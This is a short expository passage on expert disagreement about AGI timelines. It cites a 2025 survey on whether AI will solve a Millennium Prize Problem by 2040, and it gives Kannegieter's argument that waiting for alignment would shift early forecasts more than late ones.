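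Experts disagree widely even about abilities for which alignment hardly matters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics. Another quarter gave 30%. Mathematicians can check a proof regardless of the goals of the system that wrote it, so this disagreement must be mostly about capability.

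Alignment may bring forecasts together more than it separates them. Kannegieter says later AGI would make safety easier, because a decade until AGI would mean a decade of progress on safety. People who expect AGI late therefore have less reason to add a delay for alignment than people who expect it soon. If companies waited for alignment, the earliest forecasts would have to move later, while the latest might not move.
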